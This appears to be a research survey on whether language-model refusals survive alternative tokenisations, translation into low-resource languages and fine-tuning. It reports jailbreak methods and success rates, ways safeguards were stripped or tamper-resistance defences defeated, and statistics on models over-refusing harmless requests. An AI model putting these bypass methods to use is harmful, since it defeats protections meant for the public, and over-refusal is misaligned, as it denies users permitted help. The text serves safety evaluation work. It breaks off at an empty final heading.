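A cleaner test changes how a model receives a request but keeps the text the same. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser divides it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. For example, Llama 3's tokeniser always divides "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", which spell the same word. The division that the tokeniser always produces is called the canonical tokenisation. The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text, and almost none of them appear in training.

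In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) found that models still understand text in alternative tokenizations, though less well the further these are from the canonical one. Some alternatives also got harmful requests past refusal training. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) studied this weakness in detail, mainly in OLMo-2-7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. Retokenizing leaves the text identical byte for byte, so nobody can object that the request has changed, as they could when Golchin and Wetter moved requests into fictional settings.

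The researchers used 200 AdvBench requests held out of training. Every model they re-evaluated refused at least 97% of these requests in their normal form, and the original OLMo-2-7B gave no unsafe answers. When an automated attack searched for a damaging tokenisation of each request, the same model gave unsafe answers to 40%. Random tokenisations with 21 to 40 extra tokens succeeded on 22.8% of attempts. The baseline score was therefore a poor guide to refusal under both average and worst-case changes of tokenisation.

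Judge error probably accounts for part of the 40%. The judge was Llama Guard 3, and a person who read 56 answers it had flagged found 39 of them harmful. If the same proportion applied here, the attack's success rate would be about 28%. This is only a rough adjustment, because the person labelled these answers before the researchers corrected a fault in their attack tests.

How firmly the model refused a request in its normal form did not predict whether the attack would succeed on that request. Wolf and colleagues report a predictive score of 0.485, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They did not repeat this analysis after the correction either. If this result holds, even a finer measurement of direct refusal would not identify the requests most at risk.

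### Consistency training

Wolf and colleagues then tried to repair the weakness with consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same way however its input is divided. It works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the model, and keep one fixed as a reference.
2. Give the reference a prompt in canonical form and record its behaviour.
3. Give the other copy the same prompt in several random tokenisations.
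4. Adjust that copy to reduce the difference between its behaviour and the reference's.

Nobody has to write refusals or label prompts as harmful, because the target is the model's own normal behaviour. One version, output matching, compares the two copies' probabilities for each token of an answer. Another matches internal states by comparing the copies' activations at the end of the prompt.

Only the prompt's tokens change, not the answer's. Wolf and colleagues' Proposition 2 explains why this matters. Let Z be the text of a prompt, X the text of its answer and t a random tokenisation of Z. Training minimises a loss, here the average of −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer in canonical tokens. The loss is the sum of three parts:

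- H(X | Z), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when the prompt is known
- the average KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) between the true probabilities of answers and the model's
- a penalty for any probability that the model puts on other tokenisations of the answer

A perfect model can reduce the last two parts to zero, but not the first. The tokenisation t depends only on the prompt's text, so it adds no information about the answer and leaves H(X | Z) unchanged. The lowest possible loss is therefore the same as in ordinary training, and a model that reaches it gives the right probabilities for every tokenisation of the prompt. If training also split the answers into tokens at random, the model would have to predict those random choices. With two equally likely splits, this would add one bit to the lowest possible loss. One model trained this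 way produced non-canonical tokens 42% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% when only the prompts varied.

The proposition describes the best possible model, which a short training run may not reach. Output matching still reduced the original attack's success rate on OLMo-2-7B from 40% to 2.0%, and the model refused 6.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, almost the same as before. Similar training on canonical prompts alone left the attack's success rate at 32.5%, so most of the reduction came from the varied tokenisations.

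The training data also had to include harmful prompts. Training on harmless prompts alone reduced the success rate only to 31.5%, even though it removed about three quarters of the difference between the model's final-layer representations of unusual and normal tokenisations of harmful requests. Understanding therefore carried over from harmless to harmful text, but refusal mostly did not, as mismatched generalisation would predict. After training on harmful prompts alone, the model refused 46.5% of ordinary harmless instructions.

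The repair may carry over to new requests less well than the 2.0% suggests. The training and test requests both came from AdvBench, which has many near-duplicates, so some test requests probably closely resembled training ones. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, output matching reduced the attack's success rate from 39.4% to 2.2% on AdvBench, but only from 32.4% to 16.1% on requests from another collection, WildJailbreak.

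### Transfer and cost

The table shows how often OLMo-2-7B gave unsafe answers under four changes to the input, before and after training. An automated search chose the tokenisations, the added text and the character edits in the last column, while the eight character changes were random.

| Model | Unusual tokenisation | Eight random character changes | Added text | Chosen character edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
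| Before training | 40.0% | 19.5% | 65.5% | 50.0% |
| Output matching | 2.0% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 41.6% |
| Internal-state matching | 3.8% | 1.0% | 45.5% | 46.7% |

Protection carried over to random character changes, which the training did not include. This again required harmful training prompts, since the model trained on harmless ones did worse than the original, at 26.5%. Protection did not carry over reliably to attacks that add text, and output matching made OLMo-2-7B more vulnerable to them. A developer who reported only the first two columns would wrongly suggest that the repair was general.

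Internal-state matching was the only method that made both unusual tokenisations and added text less successful as attacks on all three models. It also reduced accuracy the most on the two smaller models. On Gemma 3 4B, accuracy on school maths problems fell by 54 points. The losses were smaller on OLMo-2-7B, where output matching lowered accuracy on three standard tests by about 3 to 5 points and internal-state matching lowered it by 4 to 12.

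This damage can make a model look safer because it lowers the competence term. After internal-state matching, 41% of Gemma's answers under the added-text attack were degenerate, such as one word repeated many times. The researchers reasonably counted these as harmless, and the attack's success rate fell from 46.5% to 24.5%. But about 42% of the remaining answers were unsafe, so most of the apparent improvement came from the degenerate answers.

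### What happens to the refusal signal

Wolf and colleagues also investigated why the attack works using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of a prompt from the model's internal activations. Using only canonical tokenisations, they trained one probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts and another to identify the topic of a harmful prompt. They then tested both on 63 other harmful prompts.

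The first probe classified all 63 as harmful in canonical form, but only 60.3% with random tokenisations and 31.7% under the attack. The topic probe was right 76.2% of the time in canonical form, 57.1% with random tokenisations and 58.7% under the attack. Always guessing the most common topic would score 35%. Random tokenisations weakened both signals, but the attack's search for a damaging tokenisation further weakened only the one linked to refusal. This suggests that the model often still represented the request's meaning and that the attack mainly affected compliance.

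The original probe classified 92.1% of attacked prompts as harmful after output matching on mixed prompts, compared with 33.3% after training on harmless prompts alone. The model could also still refuse. When the researchers artificially restored the signal for 80 attacked requests that the original model had answered harmfully, the rate of unsafe answers fell to 5%. They ran these tests only on OLMo-2-7B, so the explanation may not apply to other models or to ciphers.

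### Encoded requests in ordinary use

The attack requires a downloaded model or a service that accepts token numbers directly. The 40% figure therefore does not apply to people typing into a chatbot, who cannot stop the tokeniser from dividing their text in the canonical way. Someone with a downloaded model can also remove its refusals by fine-tuning, so the attack adds less to the risk than its success rate suggests.

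Anyone can type in a cipher, but few people would write to a chatbot in one without a reason, so a high rate of failure to refuse in cipher matters mainly for deliberate misuse. A low rate is reassuring only if the model can follow harmless requests in the same cipher.

Spelling mistakes are the closest of these changes to ordinary use. OLMo-2-7B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 19.5% after eight random character changes, with no search for the most damaging ones. Most people make fewer mistakes than that in a one-sentence request, and real typing errors are not random, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower. Still, a benchmark with only correctly spelled requests would not have revealed this weakness.

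## Does refusal survive a change of language?

A change of language is a much more ordinary shift than a cipher. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reports that about 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages.

### GPT-4 in 2023

Yong and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 520 AdvBench requests in English and in machine translations into twelve other languages, and people labelled the answers. GPT-4 helped with fewer than 1% of the English requests. In Zulu it helped with 53%, refused 17% and gave unclear answers to the other 30%. In each of the eight languages with more training text, it helped with at most 15% of the requests, and in Italian with only 0.6%.

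GPT-4 helped with 29% of the Hmong requests, far fewer than in Zulu, but it refused only 5%. It often named the language or translated the request into English instead of answering. Of the responses that clearly either helped or refused, 86% helped in Hmong and 76% in Zulu. The attack therefore succeeded less often in Hmong because GPT-4 is weaker in that language, rather than because it refused more firmly.

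The paper's headline figure, 79%, is the share of requests that worked in at least one of the four low-resource languages. If failures in the four languages were independent, the combined rate would be 84%. The actual figure is close to that, which suggests that a refusal in one of these languages was a poor predictor of whether GPT-4 would refuse the same request in another. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) credits Deng and colleagues with a similar finding from the same period, that harmful answers were more likely in low-resource languages.

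### Matched prompts in 60 languages

Three years later, *How I Aligned Your Model* tested newer models on MSafeTemp, a much larger set of prompts. The researchers took 200 HarmBench requests and used a language model to replace the words that made each one harmful with labelled blanks. They translated the remaining text, then filled the blanks in the target language in three ways.

For the template "How can I get into [place] without [action]?", the generic harmful version might ask about getting into a cinema without paying, the localised version might name a festival in the speaker's country, and the harmless version might ask about getting into the cinema without queueing. Because the three share a template, a model's answers show whether it is responding to the harm or only to the form of the question. The researchers also paraphrased each template twice, which gave up to 15 generic harmful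 versions of each request in each language. Localised versions are rarer because an automatic check found a suitable local reference for only 27% of the templates.

People with experience in AI safety or content moderation rated a sample of the prompts in languages they spoke well. They gave average scores of 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. When they disagreed with a "harmless" label, it was often because a softened or fictional version of a prompt still seemed harmful to them. Some apparent over-refusals may therefore be correct refusals. The ratings came from only 15 sessions and covered ten European languages and Chinese, so nobody checked the prompts in Yoruba, Zulu or Bengali.

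### Eight open models

The table gives attack success rates for the HarmBench requests and the share of matched harmless requests that each model refused. The "English template" column is the fairest baseline for the translations, because those prompts went through the same process in English. Apertus is a family of Swiss models, and GPT-OSS is an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Model | English original | English template | Translated | Localised | Harmless requests refused |
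|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

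Olmo's perfect English score did not predict its behaviour in other languages. Zero failures in 200 English requests is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1.8%, far below its 13.7% after translation. GPT-OSS and Apertus v1.5 also had perfect English scores, but their average failure rates stayed below 2% after translation. Llama had the worst English score of the eight models but ranked fifth after translation.

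Llama seems to refuse more readily in general when the language is not English, so its improvement may not mean that it recognises harm better. It refused 0.7% of the harmless requests in English, but 27.8% in Dutch and 7.7% on average. Olmo changed in the opposite direction, from refusing 11.7% of harmless requests in English to an average of 4.6%. All three Apertus models also refused fewer harmless requests outside English, while their attack success rates rose. The change of language apparently altered these five models' overall tendency to refuse. Gemma does not fit this pattern, since its attack success rate and its refusal rate for harmless requests both fell.

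Failure rates also vary widely between languages, which the averages don't show. Llama did worse in 15 of the 59 other languages than on the English template, including Japanese (14.5%) and Yoruba (16.0%). Apertus v1.5 averaged 1.9% but reached 15.5% in Yoruba. Olmo's rate was 2.4% in French and 25.8% in Albanian. The amount of available text can't fully explain these differences, because Olmo failed more often in Greek (24.4%) than in Zulu (15.2%), even though Greek has more text available.

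The direction of the gap can also depend on the requests. The researchers ran a second test in 44 languages with 500 prompts from WildGuardMix, nearly all of which already had a jailbreak framing. Gemma's failure rate had fallen in translation on HarmBench, but here it rose from 0.8% on the English originals to 3.2% in translation. Olmo again did worse in translation, and Llama again did better in translation than on the English template.

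Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS stayed at or below 0.5% on average in both tests, but GPT-OSS also refused 31.8% of the harmless HarmBench variants and 45.1% of the WildGuardMix ones. Gemma refused only 3.2% and 7.5% of the same two sets, so doubtful labels cannot explain this. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani observed in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) that GPT-OSS almost always answered harmful requests in European languages with the same short refusal in English. Qwen3.5 was better balanced on HarmBench, where it refused 3.5% of harmless requests, but it refused 17.0% on WildGuardMix.

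A low average rate of harmful answers does not show that a model refuses every variant of a request. Each HarmBench request had about 870 variants across languages, templates and fillings, and Qwen3.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 42% of the requests it had refused in the original English. For Olmo, Llama and Apertus 70B, the figure was 100%. Judge error could account for all of Qwen3.5's 42%, since a judge that wrongly flagged one in 1,600 harmless answers would produce the same figure.

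### Do local references matter?

Localised prompts succeeded less often than generic translations against most of the models, but more often against Apertus 8B on HarmBench. This comparison changed the wording as well as the reference, because the generator could rephrase a request to fit a local name. In a test that held the wording fixed for two models in twelve languages, the two kinds of prompt had attack success rates within about two points of each other.

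Still, of the requests that failed under either kind of prompt, fewer than half failed under both. The researchers conclude that local references reveal failures that translation alone misses. However, replacing one generic filling with another also often changed whether a model complied. Comparing two separate sets of generic fillings would show how much of the difference between the two kinds of prompt is due to culture.

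### A much larger gap in Qwen2.5

Results for an earlier Qwen model look far worse. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, measured how often Qwen2.5-14B complied with harmful requests in five languages. The rate was 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Qwen3.5-27B's attack success rate in the MSafeTemp test was 0.5% in Belarusian and 0.7% in Yoruba. (That test did not include Bashkir or Tajik.)

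Qwen3.5 is newer and larger, and its refusal training may well cover more languages. But the two studies also used different requests, translations, judges and measures. Ivanova defines compliance as one minus the refusal rate, so a garbled answer in Tajik counts as compliance if it contains no recognisable refusal. In Belarusian, the compliance rate was about 25% but the attack success rate was only 16%, so the definition accounts for about 9 points of the difference between the two models. The remaining 15 or so points must come from differences in the models, requests, translations or judges.

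The same calculation is not possible for Tajik or Bashkir, and the translations into those languages may be weaker. Ivanova used machine translation and checked the results using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native fluency in the languages tested. If a translation was unclear, the model may have failed to refuse because it could not interpret the request. Whether the model still internally represents such requests as harmful is a separate question.

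A more lenient judge probably does not explain the low MSafeTemp rates. When two other models relabeled 5,000 answers, the original judge was the strictest of the three because it also counted partial and dual-use help as harmful. Still, the judges agreed less in languages with less training text. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), Llama Guard 4's agreement with the original judge was 0.53 for English and 0.31 for low-resource languages. The relabeling mostly confirmed that Apertus 8B and Llama 3.1 8B did worse in translation, but it did not recheck the opposite result for Llama 3.3 70B.

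### Somali answers that are neither refusal nor help

SomaliBench separates incoherent answers from harmful ones. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, paired 100 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench with checked Somali translations. Four open-weight models answered each request once at temperature 0, with a standard English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. A Claude model labelled most of the answers as refused, complied or unclear, and Dahir labelled the 34 that Claude declined to judge. None of the English answers was labelled unclear.

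| Model | English refused | English complied | Somali refused | Somali complied | Somali unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Refusal rates fell by 40 to 93 points across the models, but harmful compliance changed much less. It rose by 12 points for Llama and 10 for Gemma, stayed the same for Qwen, and fell by 13 for Aya. Most of the lost refusals became answers in the wrong language, repeated fragments or text on another subject. An evaluation that counted every non-refusal as harmful would give Llama a failure rate of 93%, not 12%.

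The 12% is also closer to the average attack success rate of 15.9% that *How I Aligned Your Model* reports for the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, across 60 languages, not including Somali. Counting non-refusals instead of harmful answers can therefore change the result for a single model by as much as the two Qwen studies differ. This makes it plausible that much of Qwen2.5-14B's 92% in Tajik is unusable text, though only reading the answers could confirm this.

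A control with 50 harmless Somali requests showed how weak the models were in the language. Gemma gave helpful answers to 32% of them, and the other three to 2% or less. Qwen's answers were never on topic. The safety result for these three models therefore mostly reflects their poor Somali, much as a model's failure to decode a cipher can be mistaken for robustness. Oddly, Aya refused 34% of the harmless requests but only 5% of the harmful ones. Dahir labelled the harmless answers by hand under a separate rubric, so the two figures may not be comparable.

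Gemma had the highest refusal rate in Somali but may also have been the most dangerous of the four models. When Dahir reread the 30 answers labelled as compliance, only nine were in coherent Somali, and all nine came from Gemma. If the other models improved at Somali without any change to their refusal training, they might give coherent harmful answers too. Llama is the most worrying of these, because it complied in 12 of its 19 answers that were clear enough to classify.

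Three of the four models ran in compressed versions, and compression may have harmed their Somali more than their English. The English requests came from public benchmarks that may have been in the models' training data, while the Somali versions were new, so part of the gap could come from familiarity. One person translated the prompts and checked the labels. These limitations are unlikely to reverse a gap of 40 points or more, but they could change how the models rank.

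### Loss as a proportion

A gap in percentage points depends on how much a model refused to begin with. A model that refuses 80% of requests in English can lose at most 80 points, while one that refuses everything can lose 100. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, a benchmark for West African languages, instead measures the share of English refusals that disappear:

proportional loss = (R_English − R_language) / R_English

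A proportional loss of 0 means that the refusal rate is the same in both languages, and a loss of 1 means that no refusals remain. In the Somali data, Llama's refusal rate fell by 93 percentage points and Aya's fell by 78. But Llama's proportional loss is (1.00 − 0.07) / 1.00 = 0.93, and Aya's is (0.83 − 0.05) / 0.83 = 0.94. The two models lost almost the same share of their refusals, and Aya's rate fell by fewer points because it started lower.

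Faruna tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model from Google, in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. It refused about 90% of requests in English and 35% in Igala, a language with around two million speakers. The formula gives

(0.90 − 0.35) / 0.90 = 0.61,

so about three fifths of the refusals disappeared. The paper's own figure for Igala is 0.55, which is the plain difference of 0.90 − 0.35. The same slip affects the other languages. For Yoruba, where the model refused about 55%, the formula gives 0.39 instead of the reported 0.35.

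These results are weak evidence about the effect of language. Each language had only 14 prompts, and if the model refused five of the 14 in Igala, its true refusal rate could be from 13% to 65%. That is too imprecise to support the paper's ranking of the four languages, or its suggestion that refusal weakens more as training text becomes scarcer. The English prompts also made the request directly, while the others presented it as history, folklore or a conversation with a local authority. Any difference between English and the other languages could come from this framing, which weakens refusal in English too.

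The judge compounded the problem by searching for English refusal phrases, so it could miss a long refusal in Igala. It also counted answers of fewer than 20 words as likely refusals. A better test would use the same framing in both languages and have speakers of each language label the answers. Even then, the formula would count harmful and incoherent answers as equal losses, so it needs a harmful-compliance rate beside it.

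### Training in several languages

One way to address missing refusals in a language is to train the model on refusals in that language. Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU, a dataset of preference pairs for harmful requests in 12 European languages. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that others had altered to remove refusals, then used DPO on different mixes of languages to restore them. The table gives average attack success rates in the six lower-resource languages: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

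| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None, refusals removed | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All languages except English | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Multilingual training helped the large model a lot. When trained on English refusals alone, it gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian requests, and training on all 12 languages reduced this to 1.5%. For the small model, training on English alone worked better than training on all 12. The paper's figures therefore support the balanced 12-language mix only for the large model, although the paper describes it as best for both.

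One possible reason is that the small model answered less often in the user's language. After English-only training, the share of its answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If it switched to English, it could use the refusals it had just learned. The 70B model nearly always answered in the language of the request, so it had to refuse in languages that the training did not cover. Refusing in English is safe, but answering a Czech speaker's ordinary questions in English makes a model less useful.

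The full mix also had twelve times as many training examples as the English-only mix (34,668 versus 2,889), so the 70B model's improvement could come partly from the extra data. In separate runs, the small model was trained on one language at a time, which kept the amount of data roughly constant. After training in English, the attack success rate was at most 6.2% in all 12 languages. Training in Latvian reduced the rate to 8.1% in Latvian but left it at 35% in English. A model's refusals can therefore carry over well from one language to another but poorly in the other direction.

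When the training data covers more languages, refusals can also carry over to languages it lacks. The MSafeTemp study trained several models on prompts in 44 languages and tested them in 60. After training, the attack success rate in the 16 new languages was at most 1.2 points higher than in the 44 training languages. The training and test prompts came from different English sources but the same template process, so the models may have learned to respond to that form of prompt as well as to harm.

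For Olmo 3 7B, the average attack success rate across languages fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but refusal of matched harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. For Apertus 8B Instruct, attack success fell from 10.3% to 1.4% and refusal of harmless requests fell from 10.3% to 6.3%, but accuracy on school maths problems also fell, from 63.3% to 51.4%.

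## Does a refusal score say anything about a model after fine-tuning?

Further training can teach a model to refuse in more languages, but it can also undo existing refusals. This matters most for open-weight models, because people often run a different version from the one the developer tested.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to models made from other models by supervised fine-tuning, 16% to models with continued pretraining and 4% to compressed copies. Some of these are presumably the original developers' own chat versions, so outsiders' versions make up a smaller share. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations may adopt such versions without repeating the original alignment training. Developers' public reports seldom help, because they show no sign of rigorous tests on models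 without their safeguards, according to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025).

With the requests held fixed, a benchmark measures R(θ) for the released weights, while the quantity of interest is R(θ′) for weights θ′ that somebody could reach within a stated budget of data and computing. If A(θ, B) is the set of all weights within reach of budget B, there are again two ways to summarise the results:

ordinary refusal = the average of R(θ′), weighted by how often people run each θ′

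worst case = the smallest R(θ′) for any θ′ in A(θ, B)

Increasing the budget B adds options without removing any, so the worst-case score can only fall or stay the same. With an unlimited budget, somebody could train a new model from scratch, so no safeguard could pass a test that sets no limit. The worst case should also include only models that are still capable, because weights that produce only noise refuse nothing but nobody could use them to do harm.

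### Fine-tuning without bad intent

Harmless training data can weaken refusal. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on datasets of everyday instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful requests. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, the share of answers rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B. The Dolly dataset had slightly smaller effects.

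A much larger experiment on newer models found the same problem. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained eight chat models on five harmless datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. Most runs used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, while some updated every weight. They gave each of the 138 fine-tuned models 288 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. For 84 of the models, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose by at least 10 percentage points.

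Whether a model kept refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning depended largely on the training data. Training on general instructions or programming tasks weakened refusal in 54 of 63 LoRA versions of the seven main models. Training on school maths problems or medical exam questions weakened it in only 3 of 42, all of them versions of OLMo 2 13B trained on maths. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 0.7% of requests before fine-tuning. After LoRA fine-tuning, its rate was either 1.4% or less, or between 34% and 59%. Updating every weight weakened refusal more, raising the rate to between 54% and 84%.

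Results also vary with the random seed. When Cao and colleagues ran the same model and data with three different seeds, the results typically differed by 5 points, and by as much as 26. A company that fine-tunes a model twice on the same data could therefore get one version that passes a safety check and one that fails.

As with translation, a drop in refusals can overstate the rise in harm. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared a classifier for explicit refusals with Llama Guard 3 and found that they disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful requests, or about 11%. In 92% of these disagreements, the classifier detected no refusal but Llama Guard rated the answer safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) likewise found that models fine-tuned on Alpaca generally complied more often than they gave harmful answers.

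The refusal rate can also understate the change. GPT-4o mini still refused most harmful requests after fine-tuning on Dolly, but some of its answers to the rest contained threats and sexual insults that the original model did not produce. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) concludes from this that testing refusal is not enough.

### Does the earlier score predict the later one?

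The results of Cao and colleagues' experiment allow a rough test of this question, although the experiment was not designed to answer it. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered before fine-tuning, and the lowest and highest shares among its 15 LoRA versions.

| Model | Before | Lowest after | Highest after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.3% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 0.3% | 21.9% |
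| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 0.7% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 0.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 1.7% | 23.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 21.9% | 91.7% |

A model's refusal score before fine-tuning does not reliably predict how high its rate will be afterwards. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B had identical scores before fine-tuning, but the highest rate afterwards was 59.0% for one and 21.9% for the other.

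The results don't support the order claim either. The rank correlation between the "before" and "highest after" columns is about 0.13, or −0.32 without Ministral, and with so few models neither figure is reliably different from zero. The test is also weak because most of the models started out nearly tied. The six best ranged from 0.7% to 3.1%, which is two to nine requests out of 288. Ministral had the worst score both before and after fine-tuning, which suggests that a bad score may be a useful warning even if small differences between good scores mean nothing. Checking this would require more models with baseline scores as poor as Ministral's.

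Measurements of the fine-tuned models' activations were more informative. Cao and colleagues trained a probe on each original model's activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe worked about as well as before in all 138 versions, including the one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, it kept a median of 38% of its original separation between harmful and harmless requests in versions where refusal had weakened, compared with 87% in the other versions.

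Fine-tuning had therefore not erased the information that a request was harmful, although a probe cannot show whether the model uses that information. Wolf and colleagues found something similar when they changed how a request was divided into tokens. The probe's separation just before the answer also ranked the versions of a single model by how much refusal had weakened, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.93. But the separation was not comparable across different models, and measuring it requires the fine-tuned weights, so a developer cannot use it before release to predict which models will keep refusing after fine-tuning.

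### Removing refusal on purpose

Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can do so with very little data. In the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20. Ten examples raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, and 100 raised it to 80.0%.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how far this holds across newer models. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each combination of model and tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. They measured harm with StrongREJECT's graded score, on which 1 is the worst.

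Every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defence started with very different scores but all ended between 0.86 and 0.90, which leaves almost no difference for a baseline score to predict. Mistral 7B Instruct scored 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 after. Llama 3 8B Instruct, from a family with substantial safety training, reached 0.88.

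In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer than smaller ones after harmful fine-tuning. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.81, where higher scores are less safe. Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 and its 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83.

These results are more meaningful because Hossain and colleagues limited how much ability the model could lose. When they removed that limit and looked only for the most harmful score, one kind of tampering reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may agree to everything but be of little use to an attacker.

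Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of training it, in which case the budget B is close to zero. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed refusals, plus 8,164 compressed copies, all published between January 2024 and March 2026. About 89 new originals appeared each month until late 2025, when somebody released a tool that automates the removal, and about 338 a month after that. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had earlier found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, though a few very popular models probably account for much of that average.

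### Claims of durability

Several groups have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one called TAR and described it as the first method to withstand the rigorous tests its developers considered. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then repeated some of those tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

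Qi and colleagues examined a version of TAR meant to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from Llama 3 8B. TAR's developers had tested for this knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. They reported that accuracy was about that level after two fine-tuning attacks and about 45% after a third. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds and otherwise almost the same set-up. The best run of each attack reached more than 60%, close to the accuracy of the undefended model.

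The original figures were within the range of the new runs, so nobody had misreported anything. The developers had relied on too few runs. If an attack works one time in three, a single run will miss it two thirds of the time, but five runs will include at least one success 87% of the time.

A second defence, RepNoise, had a similar problem. Its developers reported that a protected Llama 2 7B still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their code presented the examples in the same order every time. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the order, at two of the training settings the worst of five runs produced a model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

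Sometimes test results were misleading even without fine-tuning. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP when it received the bare questions, but more than 45% when the same questions came in the model's usual chat format, so it still had much of the knowledge being tested. The defence also weakened ordinary refusal, raising the share of SORRY-Bench requests that got a harmful answer from 22.2% to 58.3%. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 74.4% to 1.5%. TAR's developers later released a version that passed the chat-format test but often gave nonsensical answers to harmless biology questions.

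These methods have not done much better in newer tests. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models and found that none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's ability. One tuned defence lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. However, none of the defences they tuned in this way kept the score below 0.82 under a full-strength attack.

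A defence like this could still be worth having, because it may protect against accidents and half-hearted attempts. Qi and colleagues compare it to a safe certified to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, which is a useful claim because it states the tools and the time. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that durability against fine-tuning is an incomplete standard for open-weight models, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations without training it.

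### Refusal and ability

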